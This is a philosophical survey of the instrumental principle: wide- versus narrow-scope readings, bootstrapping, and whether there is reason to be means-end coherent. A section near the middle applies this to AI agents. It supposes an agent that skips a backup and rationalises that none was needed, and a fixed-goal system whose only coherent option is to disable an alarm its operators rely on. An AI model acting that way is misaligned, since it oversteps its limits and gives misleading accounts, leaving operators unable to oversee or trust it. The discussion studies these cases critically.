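In *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, Schroeder (2005) gives three arguments from Kant's text that Hill and those who followed him were wrong about Kant.

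Kant says that moral commands, unlike hypothetical imperatives, need a special explanation because they don't depend on any end. But the wide-scope requirement applies to everyone, so it doesn't depend on any end either and would itself be a categorical imperative. Jean Hampton accepted this and concluded that Kant was wrong to think hypothetical imperatives easier to explain. Schroeder thinks it shows that Kant didn't hold the wide-scope view.

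Schroeder also argues from Kant's terminology. In the *Groundwork*, Kant calls a hypothetical imperative "assertoric" if the person has the end and "problematic" if they merely might have it. This distinction matters on the narrow reading, where people are required to take the means only once they have the end, but not on the wide reading, where the requirement is the same either way. Kant later wrote that the phrase "problematic imperatives" is contradictory, as it would be if nobody is under the imperative until they have the end.

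The remaining argument depends on which concept Kant was analysing when he called his claim analytic. He says he derives the imperative from the concept of *willing an end*, which fits the narrow reading because that reading is about people who will ends. The wide version is about all agents, so to derive it he would have had to analyse the concept of an *agent*.

Schroeder also offers Kant a way to avoid bootstrapping. On the narrow reading, someone who wills to be an axe-murderer seems required to sharpen his axe and stake out victims. But Kant distinguishes the general capacity for choice (*Willkür*) from the capacity to give oneself laws (*Wille*). Schroeder suggests that nobody can will murder in the second sense, because murder fails the test of the categorical imperative. If hypothetical imperatives concern only ends willed in that sense, they don't require the axe-murderer to take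 these steps.

Simon Rippon, in *Were Kant's hypothetical imperatives wide-scope oughts?* (2014), defends the wide interpretation against all three textual arguments and maintains that this way out can't fully solve the problem. One difficulty is that if nobody wills a murder in the relevant sense, a would-be murderer who neglects the necessary means isn't violating any hypothetical imperative. Yet Kant put the poisoner and the doctor side by side as people who need to know the means to their ends. Schroeder's textual arguments make the wide interpretation doubtful, but they don't settle which version of the principle is correct, since someone could accept that Kant held the narrow view and think he should have held the wide one.

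### Are the three ways out equally rational?

The wide-scope reading doesn't rank the three ways of escaping incoherence: intending the means, giving up the end, and giving up the belief that the means is necessary. Suppose a student intends to go to medical school and believes she will get in only if she now intends to take the entrance exam, but doesn't intend to take it. If she stops believing the exam is necessary just because she isn't going to take it, she satisfies the wide-scope requirement as fully as if she had decided to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* notes that giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two responses. Giving up the end, though, can look more like getting out of the requirement than complying with it.

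Schroeder pressed this objection with a related case, in which people believe they ought to do something but don't intend to. They could follow their conscience and form the intention, or they could rationalise by changing their view of what they ought to do because they aren't going to do it. Under a wide-scope requirement, both responses comply equally well. Way finds the same contrast in cases involving means and ends. Deciding on the means because you are going to pursue the end is part of being resolute, while dropping the end because you aren't going to take the means is usually irresolute.

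Way answers that the wide requirement covers only which attitudes a person has together, while rationality also depends on what those attitudes are based on. A person can hold a belief irrationally, out of wishful thinking, even if the evidence supports it well. So any theory of rationality needs separate *basing principles* about which attitudes are good grounds for which others. One candidate is that a belief is a good ground for dropping an attitude only if its truth would be a reason against that attitude. The fact that the student won't take the exam is no evidence that the exam is optional, so her change of mind breaks this principle even though it makes her coherent. Brunero and Broome defend the wide reading in broadly the same way.

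Schroeder had anticipated this kind of reply and argued that it brings back the narrow reading. If some further principle forbids people to change the belief, they can satisfy both principles only by forming the intention. But basing principles only forbid the student to change her mind on bad grounds, so she can still stop believing that the exam is necessary if she learns that the school has abolished it.

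Kolodny's objection is more technical. He agrees that being coherent isn't enough, since a bolt of lightning could jolt someone out of an inconsistency without their having done anything rational. He proposes a test. A person can be under a requirement to avoid a conflict between two attitudes only if they could resolve it in either direction by reasoning, starting from one attitude and revising the other. Reasoning has to start from the content of an attitude, and *not* intending something has no content. So the student can't reason from her lack of an intention to giving up medicine. (She could reason from the *belief* that she lacks the intention, but an incoherent person need not have that belief.)

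Way rejects the test because it is too demanding. The student may *know* that the exam is necessary, in which case she cannot rationally stop believing it. But it is still irrational for her to have that knowledge and the end without intending to take the exam. This seems right, because a set of attitudes can be defective even if some of the attitudes in it are faultless.

In *The Real Symmetry Problem(s) for Wide-Scope Accounts of Rationality* (2014), Lord finds these defences plausible on the whole but thinks they miss the best version of the objection, which depends on the difference between complying with a requirement and escaping it. Someone whose friend releases them from a promise has neither kept nor broken it. Similarly, a student who gives up medicine seems to have escaped the requirement to intend to take the exam, but the wide-scope reading counts her as complying.

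Lord prefers a narrow requirement that extends over time. Someone who has the end and the belief at one time is required to intend the means by a later time, unless something cancels the requirement, as dropping the end does. This answers one of Brunero's objections to the narrow reading. If the ruler has his ambition on Monday and gives it up on Tuesday, a simple narrow requirement carried over from Monday implies that he has failed to do what was required, but on Lord's version he has done nothing wrong.

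The two sides are now much closer, since both allow the ruler to abandon his ambition without fault. They still disagree about Monday, when, on Lord's version, the ruler is required to intend a killing. That is acceptable if the requirement is merely a standard of coherence, but if it is supposed to be normative, Lord's version has the original bootstrapping problem for as long as the ruler keeps his ambition.

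On the wide reading, someone who has never thought about medicine complies with a requirement about entrance exams, just as people who never drive comply with the law against drunk driving. The first case may also sound odd, but prohibitions often work this way. Fogal uses the comparison with law to distinguish a rule's *jurisdiction*, roughly the people it governs, from the conditions in which it applies to them. He uses this distinction to build improved versions of both readings, and then finds it unclear where the debate should go next.

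### Ends the agent cannot drop

The wide reading seemed to avoid bootstrapping because the ruler could give up his ambition. Setiya, drawing on Greenspan's 1975 paper, asked what happens if he can't. The argument uses a principle about how "ought" passes from ends to means: anyone who ought to do something also ought to take whatever means are necessary for doing it. It goes as follows:

1. The ruler ought to drop his ambition, drop his belief about the means, or intend to kill his rival.
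2. He is unable to drop either the ambition or the belief.
3. So intending to kill his rival is a necessary means to doing what he ought to do.
4. So he ought to intend to kill his rival.

The same argument works if we replace "ought" with "has a reason". It requires that someone could be unable to give up an intention. Way imagines a smoker who is psychologically incapable of giving up the intention to smoke. For readers who doubt this is possible, he adds someone who has the technology to keep the intention in place and will use it only if the smoker is about to give up the intention.

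Some philosophers reject the principle that takes us from step 3 to step 4. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and can't review it without accepting the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so perhaps he ought not to accept. Broome put a similar counterexample to Way, who replied that it doesn't block the argument. The professor's acceptance is necessary but not sufficient for the review, whereas intending to kill the rival is both necessary and sufficient for satisfying the wide requirement. A principle restricted to means that are both necessary and sufficient is enough for Setiya's argument.

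Way's own reply depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason for having an attitude. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who *intends* to drink an unpleasant toxin. The prize is a benefit of having the intention, but nothing about drinking the toxin makes it worth doing. Philosophers call the prize a *state-given* reason because it depends on the state of intending. The fact that the toxin would make you ill is an *object-given* reason against the intention because it depends on the action you would intend.

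Way argues that state-given reasons pass to necessary means but object-given reasons don't. His example is Harry, who can afford to give money to charity and has good reason to do so. But Harry is psychologically unable to intend to give unless he also intends to tell all his colleagues. Telling them would only irritate them, and he could give the money without telling anyone. So Harry has an object-given reason to intend to give but none to intend to tell, even though he can't have the first intention without the second.

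According to Way, the reason to avoid means-end incoherence is also object-given. It is the fact that the means is necessary for the end. In the ruler's case, this fact counts against intending to stay in power *without* intending the killing. It doesn't support the killing, even if the ruler has no other way to avoid that combination. This seems the best answer to Setiya, provided that a fact about means and ends can be a reason of this kind.

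Michael Bratman answers differently. He thinks people have a reason to be coherent because they have a reason to govern themselves. Someone who can't revise an end can't govern himself in that area, so the reason disappears and can't become a reason to intend the means. Bratman acknowledges two difficulties. The ruler would still be irrational if he didn't intend the killing, so a person could be irrational without having a reason to be coherent. And someone might not know that one of their ends is fixed. They could reflect carefully and decide to intend the means, which looks very much like self-governance. Brunero concludes that Bratman's reason would still be present in such a case, and the unwanted conclusion would return. This reply is convincing, because people often don't know, while deliberating, what they are unable to do.

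### Raz's argument from disjunctions

Joseph Raz's objection applies even if the ruler is free to give up his end. Raz holds that people have a reason to do whatever would make them conform to the reasons that apply to them. The wide-scope requirement gives the ruler three ways to conform, and intending to kill his rival is one of them. So if he has a reason to satisfy the requirement, he has a reason to intend the killing.

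Way points out that this would give you a reason to intend to take all your green books off the shelf, even if you had no interest in putting them on the roof, because you can't put them there without first taking them down. Broome's counterexample to Raz's principle is someone who has a reason to relieve pangs of hunger. Eating a sandwich would relieve them, and so would suicide, but it seems wrong to infer that hunger gives this person a reason to kill themselves.

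Raz accepts that there is such a reason and explains that mentioning it sounds odd because other reasons vastly outweigh it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a wide-scoper can then say that the ruler likewise has a reason to intend the killing, but one too heavily outweighed to be worth mentioning. Raz's principle therefore doesn't count against the wide reading in particular. If the principle is false, the objection fails, and if it is true, its consequence for the ruler is no stranger than its consequence for hungry people. Way's distinction offers another reply, because it blocks the inference from a reason against the combination to a reason for any one of the attitudes that would avoid it.

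### Combining the readings

Several philosophers have tried to keep something from each side. Way's version of the principle leaves the belief outside the requirement and puts the end inside it:

If B(E only if I(M)), then O(if I(E), then I(M)).

Someone who believes that the means is necessary can comply by intending the means or by dropping the end, but not by dropping the belief. This reading fits the common judgment that changing the belief is different from the other two responses. Brunero objects that it has the same problem with irrational beliefs as the narrow reading. Suppose a man believes that he will pass his driving test only if he intends to shave his head. If he then realizes that this belief is irrational and drops it, he hardly seems to have failed to comply with anything.

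Sam Shpall proposes distinguishing *requirements* from *commitments*. Requirements are wide-scope because they settle what is rational once everything is taken into account, and a foolish attitude can't settle that. But people's attitudes also commit them to things, and these commitments are narrow-scope. The ruler's ambition commits him to intending the killing, but doesn't make that intention rationally required. This explains why an end and its means seem specially connected, and it fits Korsgaard's idea that willing an end is a commitment.

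In work beginning in 2015, Alex Worsnip combines wide-scope requirements with the view that the meaning of "ought" in ordinary language varies with context. On this view, people can truly say "if you intend to stay in power, you ought to kill your rival", even though the requirement that explains the ruler's irrationality is wide-scope. Michael Titelbaum argued, also in 2015, that a narrow-scope requirement can be derived from wide-scope ones. If he is right, accepting wide-scope requirements doesn't rule out all narrow-scope ones.

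### Abandoned tasks and fixed goals

The two readings describe a refusal differently. Suppose an agent built on a language model must free space on a hospital's server by midnight. It finds that it can succeed only if it now decides to delete patient records that exist nowhere else, so it stops and tells the user that it won't finish. Assume for now that the agent did intend to finish. On the wide reading, its attitudes are coherent because it has given up the end. On the simple narrow reading, it was required to intend the deletion once it had the end and believed that this intention was necessary. Lord's cancelling conditions excuse it for stopping, but only after a period in which that requirement applied. If the requirement is meant to establish what the agent ought to do, the wide reading gives the better account.

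A refusal is coherent in this way only if the agent gives up the end. If it declines to delete the records but keeps working towards the midnight deadline, still believing that nothing else will free enough space, it is means-end incoherent. To tell whether it has given up the end, one would have to look at what it does next, such as whether it keeps working on the job and whether it reports the job as unfinished. The agent that skipped its backup left less evidence, because it announced no change of plan before ending its turn.

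However, a coherent refusal isn't necessarily a good one. On the wide-scope reading, an agent is just as coherent if it abandons a harmless migration because the backup would take too long. An agent that has made no backup could also write that a job this small doesn't need one, and carry on. If its belief has really changed, it is now coherent, but it has rationalised in the way Schroeder described. A test only for means-end incoherence would miss this, so developers would also need to check what the new belief was based on.

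Other systems might be unable to give up a goal. A developer could train a goal into a model so firmly that nothing the model reads or works out will remove it, or add software that restores the goal whenever the model is about to abandon it, like the intervener in Way's example. Repeating an instruction at every step isn't enough, since a model can receive an instruction without intending to carry it out. Suppose a system that can't give up its goal intends to keep a service running, and learns that it will succeed only if it intends to disable an alarm that its operators rely on. Since this belief is true and well supported, the system's only coherent option is to intend to disable the alarm.

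It doesn't follow that the system ought to disable the alarm. Bratman could say that the system has no reason to be coherent about an end it can't revise. But the system might have no information that its goal is fixed, and might weigh its options as carefully as the person in Brunero's rejoinder. Way's answer doesn't depend on what information the system has about itself. On this view, the fact that the service will fail unless the system disables the alarm is a reason not to intend to keep the service running without also intending to disable the alarm, but it isn't a reason to disable the alarm.

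If the system keeps its goal but never intends to disable the alarm, it will be incoherent for as long as the situation lasts. Its operators should prefer this to the system becoming coherent by intending to disable the alarm. Developers who want a system to be reliably both coherent and safe therefore have to leave it able to abandon its goals.

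## Whether there is reason to be means-end coherent

The operators of a system with a fixed, dangerous goal have good reason to want it to stay incoherent. It is less clear whether the system itself has any reason to become coherent, or whether anyone ever does. The narrow and wide readings describe what the instrumental principle requires, but they don't explain why an agent should care about meeting that requirement. Since 2005 some philosophers have argued that there is nothing to explain, because we have no reason to be coherent as such. Others have tried to identify the reason.

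### Two facts to explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two claims that a theory of means-end coherence has to account for:

- *The violation claim:* anyone who is means-end incoherent breaks some requirement.
- *The satisfaction claim:* anyone who gets out of incoherence, by whatever route, satisfies a requirement that they would not have satisfied by staying in it.

The woman who intends to renew her passport but doesn't decide to send off the form seems to have broken some rule. She can put that right by deciding to send the form. She can also put it right, in one respect, by giving up on the passport, even if she badly needs one.

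Finding some consideration in favour of coherence isn't enough, since others might outweigh it. John Broome pointed out in 1999 that an incoherent person seems to have broken a requirement, not merely ignored one consideration among many.

The reason also has to be present in every case, which was the difficulty for Korsgaard's argument about a will that always fails. A reason to be *disposed* to be coherent has the same limitation, because it need not be a reason to be coherent in a particular case. Niko Kolodny doubts that there is even a good general reason to have the disposition. People can become coherent by changing an attitude they ought to change or one they ought to keep, so a tendency towards coherence may not bring them closer to the attitudes they have reason to have.

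### Raz on the myth of instrumental rationality

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that philosophers have confused two things that have little to do with each other. One is the reasons people have to take means. According to Raz's "facilitative principle", someone who has an undefeated reason to do something also has a reason to carry out any one of the plans that would make it possible. This doesn't depend on what the person's ends are. Raz imagines Annabel, who has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. Feeding the child is not one of her ends, but she has a reason to feed him and therefore a reason to buy food. A would-be murderer has no reason to buy poison, because there is no reason for the murder.

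People can also fail by not pursuing the ends they have. Raz describes a woman who has resolved to buy a car and agrees that she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. Raz calls this an "executive defect", meaning that her capacity to carry out her decisions is not working properly. This is a flaw in her as an agent whether or not the car is worth buying.

On this account, coherence is a standard for evaluating how well someone is functioning, as there are standards for good eyesight. A mind that works well is valuable because we couldn't achieve much without one. But this doesn't give anyone a reason to function well on every occasion. For example, someone who can't get rid of the intention to kill their boss has no reason to become an effective killer.

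Raz also denies that there is a special standard for means, and so he calls instrumental rationality a myth. Suppose a teacher believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays and cares about teaching well, but is too self-indulgent to write any. Another teacher believes that they ought to care about teaching well, but is too self-indulgent to start caring. Only the first teacher is failing to take a means to an end, but both are weak-willed, and Raz thinks they fall short of the same standard. Chronic indecision can likewise keep people from adopting ends as well as from pursuing them.

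The definition of incoherence covers more than means in the everyday sense. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan discusses someone who intends to respect another person's privacy and concludes that they should knock before entering the room. On this occasion, knocking is what respecting the person's privacy consists in, rather than a tool for producing respect. Yet someone who has this end, believes that they will achieve it only if they intend to knock, and doesn't intend to knock still fits the definition. Sylvan concludes that practical reasoning has a structure of its own, but not an instrumental one. The case supports Raz's doubts about the label more than his doubts about the requirement, since the person who doesn't intend to knock still seems to have gone wrong.

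In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, published later in 2005, Raz adds that people often lack an intention to take the means without being irrational. In one of his examples, a smoker has twice tried to cut down and failed. He now believes that only stopping altogether will work, but he is still working up the nerve to adopt that plan. This is a convincing case of blameless delay, but it doesn't conflict with the violation claim, because the smoker doesn't believe that he must form the intention *now* and so isn't incoherent by the definition.

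A more serious problem for Raz is that telling people they are incoherent seems to do more than appraise them. An optician who tells you that your eyesight is poor is not calling on you to see better, but someone who points out the car buyer's incoherence to her is calling on her to change her mind. Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *Coherence as Competence*, quotes Kolodny's remark that claims about rationality "can function as advice, not just appraisal". Raz can partly answer this, because people usually believe that their ends are worth pursuing. If the buyer thinks the car is worth having, she will also think there is a reason to make an offer. The reasons she believes she has would then make her feel called on to act, whether or not they exist. But this doesn't help with people who pursue ends they think are bad, like the man looking for rum at midnight against his better judgment.

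### Is one of the attitudes always at fault?

Kolodny's scepticism begins from cases in which we can explain what has gone wrong without a principle of coherence. If the madman who intends to set off a nuclear war doesn't intend to press the button, he is incoherent, but he ought not to intend the war in the first place. If every incoherent person has some attitude that they ought to change anyway, then incoherence is only a sign of that fault, and we can explain the violation claim without supposing that anyone ought to be coherent as such. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have since defended versions of this idea.

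To make the idea general, one has to show that in any situation the agent ought not to believe that the end depends on intending the means, or ought not to intend the end, or ought to intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia reconstructs an argument for this:

1. Suppose that it is not the case that the agent ought not to have the belief. Then, since the agent is considering the matter, they ought to have it.
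2. Suppose also that it is not the case that they ought not to intend the end. Then they ought to intend it.
3. People ought to intend an end only if they ought to achieve it. So the agent ought to achieve the end.
4. If someone ought to achieve an end, and ought to believe that this depends on intending a certain means, they ought to intend the means.
5. So the agent ought to intend the means.

Step 2 looks false. Suppose you ought to take a can of beans from a shelf that holds two equally good ones. You are permitted to intend to take the can on the left, but you aren't required to, because you may take the other instead. Now suppose you intend to take the left-hand can and correctly believe that you will get it only if you now intend to reach past the soup, but you don't intend to reach past the soup. You are incoherent, but your end is permitted, your belief is true, and you aren't required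 to reach past the soup, because the other can is within easy reach.

One reply is that once you have chosen the left-hand can, your intention makes it the one you ought to take. But this implies that intentions create reasons, which is what made the narrow reading of the principle unattractive. The implication is less alarming when the intention only breaks a tie, but Broome and Brunero reject it even then.

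Fink (2023) explains in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* that Kiesewetter and Lord count only reasons that are available to the agent. On their view, a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational if having it guarantees that the agent is failing to respond to a decisive available reason. This works well for people who believe that they ought to do something but don't intend to. If their evidence for the belief is good enough, they ought to form the intention, and if it isn't, they ought not to have the belief. Fink argues that the view doesn't work for means-end incoherence. Suppose someone intends to recover from a deep trauma and intends not to smoke, and both intentions are permissible. Owing to odd circumstances, they also have good evidence that they can't recover without smoking, and they believe it. Fink says this person is incoherent, although they have no decisive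 reason against any of these attitudes.

Cases like these count against the view that some single attitude is always at fault, but the *combination* of intentions may still always be one the agent ought not to have. Intentions affect one another's chances of success. If I intend to water the garden, I am less likely to succeed in drying the laundry there, so it makes sense to ask which pair of intentions I have most reason to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives roughly the following argument about pairs. If you don't intend the means, you ought to believe that you don't. Since you also believe that achieving the end depends on intending the means, you ought to conclude that you won't achieve the end. You would therefore gain nothing by intending the end, and any intention has some drawback. So it would be better to intend neither the end nor the means than to intend the end alone. It may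 be better still to intend both.

This account covers the example of the beans and also applies to Fink's patient, who would do better either to accept the smoking or to stop planning on a recovery. But it assumes that people who lack an intention ought to believe they lack it. The woman with the passport may have good reason to think she has already decided to send the form, if she seems to remember deciding but never quite did.

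The argument also doesn't explain the satisfaction claim. Suppose the woman ought to keep her belief about the form, intend to renew her passport and intend to send the form. If she instead ends up with none of these attitudes, she is coherent, but it isn't clear which requirement she has satisfied. She has met a necessary condition of having the right attitudes. But if that were enough, someone who ought to post a letter would do something they ought to do by burning it, because posting or burning it is a necessary condition of posting it. Either intending to send the form or being incoherent is likewise a necessary condition of intending to send it, so the woman would have satisfied a requirement even if she had stayed incoherent.

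### The poisoned coffee

Kolodny's 2005 transparency account explains the satisfaction claim by appealing to what incoherent people believe about their reasons. They can realise that some attitude has to change, so they ought to form a view about which one, and rationality then requires them to follow that view. When we tell someone that it would be irrational not to take the means, we are pointing to what they already think they have reason to do. Because they may be mistaken, the requirement has authority from their point of view but may have no actual reason behind it. This explains why the charge of irrationality sounds like advice even when the person would do better to ignore it.

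Kolodny's account has trouble with the case of a woman who intends to kill her boss and believes she will do so only if she intends to poison the office coffee, which she doesn't yet intend. She knows she ought to give up the whole idea, but instead she comes to intend to poison the coffee. She has acted against reason and against her own judgment about what she has reason to do. Yet she now satisfies *some* requirement that she was violating before, because her plans fit together. The account can't explain this, since its only requirements are to form a judgment about one's reasons and to follow it.

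Kolodny could reply that the poisoner has merely become more dangerous. But Wallace's example of the rum-buyer makes it plausible that skill in pursuing bad ends is a form of rationality, and if it is, she has improved in that respect.

The account also assumes that incoherent people can always find out that they are incoherent. Lasonen-Aarnio describes Ace, who believes both a claim and its negation. He can't access one of the two beliefs, so he would find nothing inconsistent even if he surveyed his mind as carefully as he could. Intentions can be hidden in the same way. Such a person breaks a requirement of coherence but isn't *blatantly* irrational, and it would be unfair to say that they already think they have reason to change.

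### Deriving the principle from requirements on belief

Another approach is to treat means-end incoherence as a fault in a person's beliefs. Philosophers who take it, known as cognitivists about practical rationality, start from the idea that intending to do something involves having a belief about it. Gilbert Harman proposed in 1976 that it involves believing that you will do it, and Kieran Setiya has defended a version of the same idea. Suppose you intend to E, believe that you will E only if you intend to M, and don't intend to M. The derivation goes like this:

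1. You believe that you will E, because you intend to.
2. You believe that you will E only if you intend to M.
3. Rationality requires people who believe P, and believe that Q is true if P is, to believe Q.
4. So you must come to believe that you intend to M, or drop one of the beliefs in steps 1 and 2.

Dropping the belief in step 1 means no longer intending to E, and dropping the belief in step 2 means no longer thinking that the means is necessary. Either way, you stop being incoherent. But the remaining option is to *believe* that you intend to M, which isn't the same as intending to M. The woman with the passport could believe that she has decided to send the form when she hasn't. Her beliefs would then satisfy this requirement, but she would still be means-end incoherent. Setiya answers that a false belief about one's own intention is itself irrational here. That needs an argument,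 because false beliefs are not usually incoherent.

Michael Bratman's best-known counterexample targets step 1. A cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home. But he knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to go on autopilot and ride past it, so he doesn't believe that he will stop. Suppose he also believes that he will get to the shop only if he now intends to turn off at the church, and he doesn't intend to turn off there. He is means-end incoherent, but he doesn't have the belief that the derivation starts from.

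Wallace's version needs only the weaker assumption that people who intend to do something believe that it is *possible* that they will do it. The forgetful cyclist believes that much. The derivation then becomes:

1. You don't intend to M, and you believe that you don't.
2. You believe that if you don't intend to M, it is not possible for you to E.
3. So you are rationally required to believe that it is not possible for you to E, if you keep the beliefs in steps 1 and 2.
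4. But you intend to E, so you believe that it is possible.
5. Your beliefs are therefore inconsistent if you draw the conclusion, and you are failing to believe what follows from them if you don't.

Even this assumption may be too strong. Someone could plan to go shopping on a public holiday without considering whether the shops will be open. Richard Holton adapts a case of Elizabeth Anscombe's in which a man is certain he will break down under torture but is determined not to. His determination looks like an intention, although he doesn't regard success as a live possibility.

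Step 1 also faces a difficulty, because people can fail to notice that they lack an intention. Wallace answers that rationality requires them to be aware of this lack in this context, though not in general. It is hard to see why they should have to keep track of this one missing intention, out of all the things they don't intend, unless they already need it for their plans. If that is the explanation, the practical requirement explains the requirement on belief, rather than the other way round.

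Robert Binkley had used a still weaker assumption in 1965, that people who intend to E don't believe that they *won't*. On his version, you believe that you don't intend to M, and that you won't E unless you intend to M, so you should conclude that you won't E. You would then no longer intend to E. But if you know that you don't intend to M, the evidence supports only the conclusion that you won't E, so you would have to give up the end. Forming the intention to M is usually the obvious solution, but it would not be a response to the evidence.

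Raz accepts for the sake of argument that instrumentally irrational people have inconsistent beliefs, but he denies that this is what is wrong with them. On Wallace's account, their mistake is to believe that something is possible when it isn't. That mistake usually matters because it leads people to waste effort, but the incoherent person makes no effort, and Raz writes that this "appears to be his saving grace." He also denies that there is any reason to avoid contradictions as such. We all know that some of our beliefs are false, and learning that a particular group is inconsistent doesn't tell us which to give up. In the sorites paradox, a few plausible claims about heaps of sand lead to a contradiction, and most philosophers go on accepting them while they look for the error. So even if cognitivists could derive the requirement of means-end coherence from requirements on belief, they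 would still have to explain why we have reason to satisfy the requirements on belief.

### What the reason might be

A reason to be means-end coherent would have to apply to beliefs and intentions together. This is awkward because reasons for beliefs are normally evidence that the beliefs are true, whereas reasons for intentions normally concern what is worth doing. Philosophers who defend coherence directly try to find a reason that covers both.

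Bratman proposes that we have reason to be means-end coherent because we have reason to govern ourselves. The discussion of ends that an agent cannot drop raised one difficulty for this proposal, but the proposal has an important advantage over a reason to be *disposed* to be coherent. Bratman holds that coherence is part of governing oneself, not just something that tends to produce self-governance, so each lapse is a small failure of self-governance and the reason would apply each time. It is doubtful whether the reason is strict enough. Bratman compares it to our reasons not to torture and to care for our children, but self-governance in choosing a can of beans doesn't seem to matter very much. A modest bribe to remain incoherent for a minute might outweigh it, and the person who took the bribe would still be incoherent.

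Way points to a more mundane problem, which is wasted effort. People who intend an end keep track of their progress towards it and stay ready to take steps, and all of this is wasted if they don't intend a necessary means. The problem is real, whether the end is good or bad. But it depends on whether the means really is necessary, not on whether the agent believes it is. If the passport office will in fact renew the woman's passport automatically, she is incoherent, but her attention isn't wasted for lack of the form. If the form is necessary and she talks herself out of believing so, she is coherent but still wastes her attention.

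Wasted attention may also be hard to combine with Way's answer to Setiya's argument. That answer relied on the reason against incoherence being object-given, but wasted attention looks like a state-given reason, as the billionaire's prize was.

In a 2021 book, Alex Worsnip argues that facts about coherence are reasons to *deliberate* in a certain way. Someone deciding what to do about medical school should rule out the combination of intending to go, believing that the exam is necessary, and not intending to take it, then choose among the remaining combinations by considering the reasons for each. This fits the satisfaction claim well because every coherent combination remains available. It also doesn't imply that the ruler has a reason to intend a murder. Worsnip holds that people should rule out incoherent combinations simply because it is fitting to do so.

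Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, find this too indirect. People who notice that they are incoherent seem to revise their attitudes because something is wrong with the combination, not because they couldn't have reached it by deliberating properly. One can agree with them and still accept Worsnip's view of how to deliberate, but then what is wrong with the combination has to explain why "it is fitting" to deliberate that way.

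The violation claim may also make incoherence sound more clear-cut than it is. Daniel Fogal suggested in 2020 explaining structural rationality in terms of pressures instead of strict requirements. Sylvan accepts this and describes the pressure of an end as an apparent reason to intend the means. Lasonen-Aarnio's examples support the idea that incoherence can be bad to different degrees. One is Ace's hidden inconsistency. Another is Di, who has concluded after careful study that some contradictions are true, and so believes both a sentence and its negation. She looks less irrational than someone who does so through carelessness. Lasonen-Aarnio's own explanation is that typical incoherent people show a bad disposition that would also lead them to go wrong in many other situations.

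The idea of pressure fits the person who would rather risk being late on a bicycle than steal a car. It seems to fit the car buyer less well, who is neither torn nor uncertain. A defender of pressure could say that in her case there is no opposing pressure. They would also have to explain why giving up the car would be as good a way out as making an offer, when the pressure from her end is only towards making an offer. Perhaps the pressure disappears when she gives up the end, as the requirement does on Lord's version of the narrow reading.

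### Attitudes that cannot all succeed

In his 2020 book, John Brunero gives up the search for a reason to be means-end coherent. The car buyer intends to buy the car and believes she will get it only if she intends to make an offer, but she doesn't intend to make one. Either her belief is false or her intention will fail. Brunero takes the function of a belief to be representing things correctly and the function of an intention to be controlling action effectively, so her incoherence guarantees that at least one of these attitudes will fail to perform its function. He doesn't think that having these functions gives anyone a reason. A liver has the function of filtering the blood, and we can say that it is failing without saying that it ought to do better.

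Brunero also explains why the car buyer would feel called on to change. He thinks that intending an end, unlike merely hoping for it, partly consists in feeling pressure to intend the necessary means when someone points out that you don't. Because this pressure comes from the nature of intention, people feel it even if their end is terrible or they think it is bad. This gives the right result about the poisoned coffee. The woman who comes to intend the poisoning has removed the guarantee of failure, but she had no reason to do so.

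Byeong Lee (2025), in *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, objects that incoherent people are open to criticism and can't answer it by saying they have no reason to be coherent. If someone intends to visit Venice, believes that this requires a ticket and doesn't intend to buy one, we can justify calling them irrational by pointing to a valid form of practical reasoning: "I shall visit Venice; buying a ticket is necessary for visiting Venice; so I shall buy a ticket." Lee calls it valid because, if the premise about the ticket is true, the intention to go can't be realised unless the intention to buy is too. Lee adds that rules like this have default standing in our practice of asking for and giving justifications, and that they bind all rational beings.

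The rule does show which intentions fit together, and it entitles us to call the traveller irrational. Brunero agrees, but he denies that this implies a reason to be coherent, and the rule's validity helps Lee less here. A valid argument from a false premise doesn't give anyone a reason to believe its conclusion, and "I shall poison the coffee" follows from the intention to kill the boss just as buying the ticket follows from the intention to visit Venice. Lee is right that the poisoner can't escape criticism by saying "I have no reason to be coherent", but we can criticise her for being ineffective without recommending that she become effective.

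Brunero's explanation doesn't cover every kind of incoherence, and others have tried to make it more general. On Fullhart and Martinez's theory, a set of attitudes is coherent just in case there is a logically possible world in which all of them are satisfied and in which the agent still has exactly those attitudes and absences of attitudes. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention is satisfied if the agent carries it out. Their example is someone who intends to officiate at a friend's wedding, believes that this requires getting ordained, and has no intention of getting ordained. With the belief written out in full, the test runs as follows:

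1. For the intention to be satisfied, she has to officiate.
2. For the belief to be satisfied, it has to be true that she will officiate only if she now intends to get ordained.
3. So in any world where both are satisfied, she intends to get ordained.
4. But she is someone who does not intend to get ordained.
5. So there is no such world, and she is incoherent.

Step 4 is essential because, without it, her belief and her intention could both succeed in a world where she does intend to get ordained. Fink's simplest version of the theory concerns only the success of attitudes the person has. It therefore applies to the patient who intends to recover and intends *not* to smoke, but not to someone who merely lacks the intention to take the means. Fink treats this version as a first step and adds the condition that it must be transparent to the person that their attitudes can't all succeed. This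 condition would excuse Ace, whose inconsistency is hidden from him.

Fullhart and Martinez's theory has some surprising results. For example, suppose you believe that it is raining and that if it is raining the match is off, but you have not formed the belief that the match is off. The theory doesn't count you as incoherent, because both your beliefs could be true while you lack the third. Fullhart and Martinez accept this and conclude that the usual requirement to believe what follows from your beliefs needs reformulating.

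Wooram Lee, in *Coherence as the Possibility of Joint Success*, argues that theories of this kind face a dilemma. Given standard assumptions about when attitudes are satisfied, they have unacceptable consequences. If their defenders change those assumptions to avoid the consequences, the theories can no longer explain some central cases of incoherence. We can construct a seemingly unacceptable consequence with someone who intends to go shopping on Thursday, has forgotten this, and believes they have no such intention. There is no world in which this belief is true and they still have the intention, so the theory implies that they are incoherent. But they seem only to have made a mistake about their own mind. Wooram Lee proposes that attitudes are incoherent when they can't all fulfil their functional *roles*. This is closer to Brunero's idea that attitudes have jobs, and may be better able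 to treat the forgetful shopper as merely mistaken, depending on what the roles are.

### Reasons a language model could have

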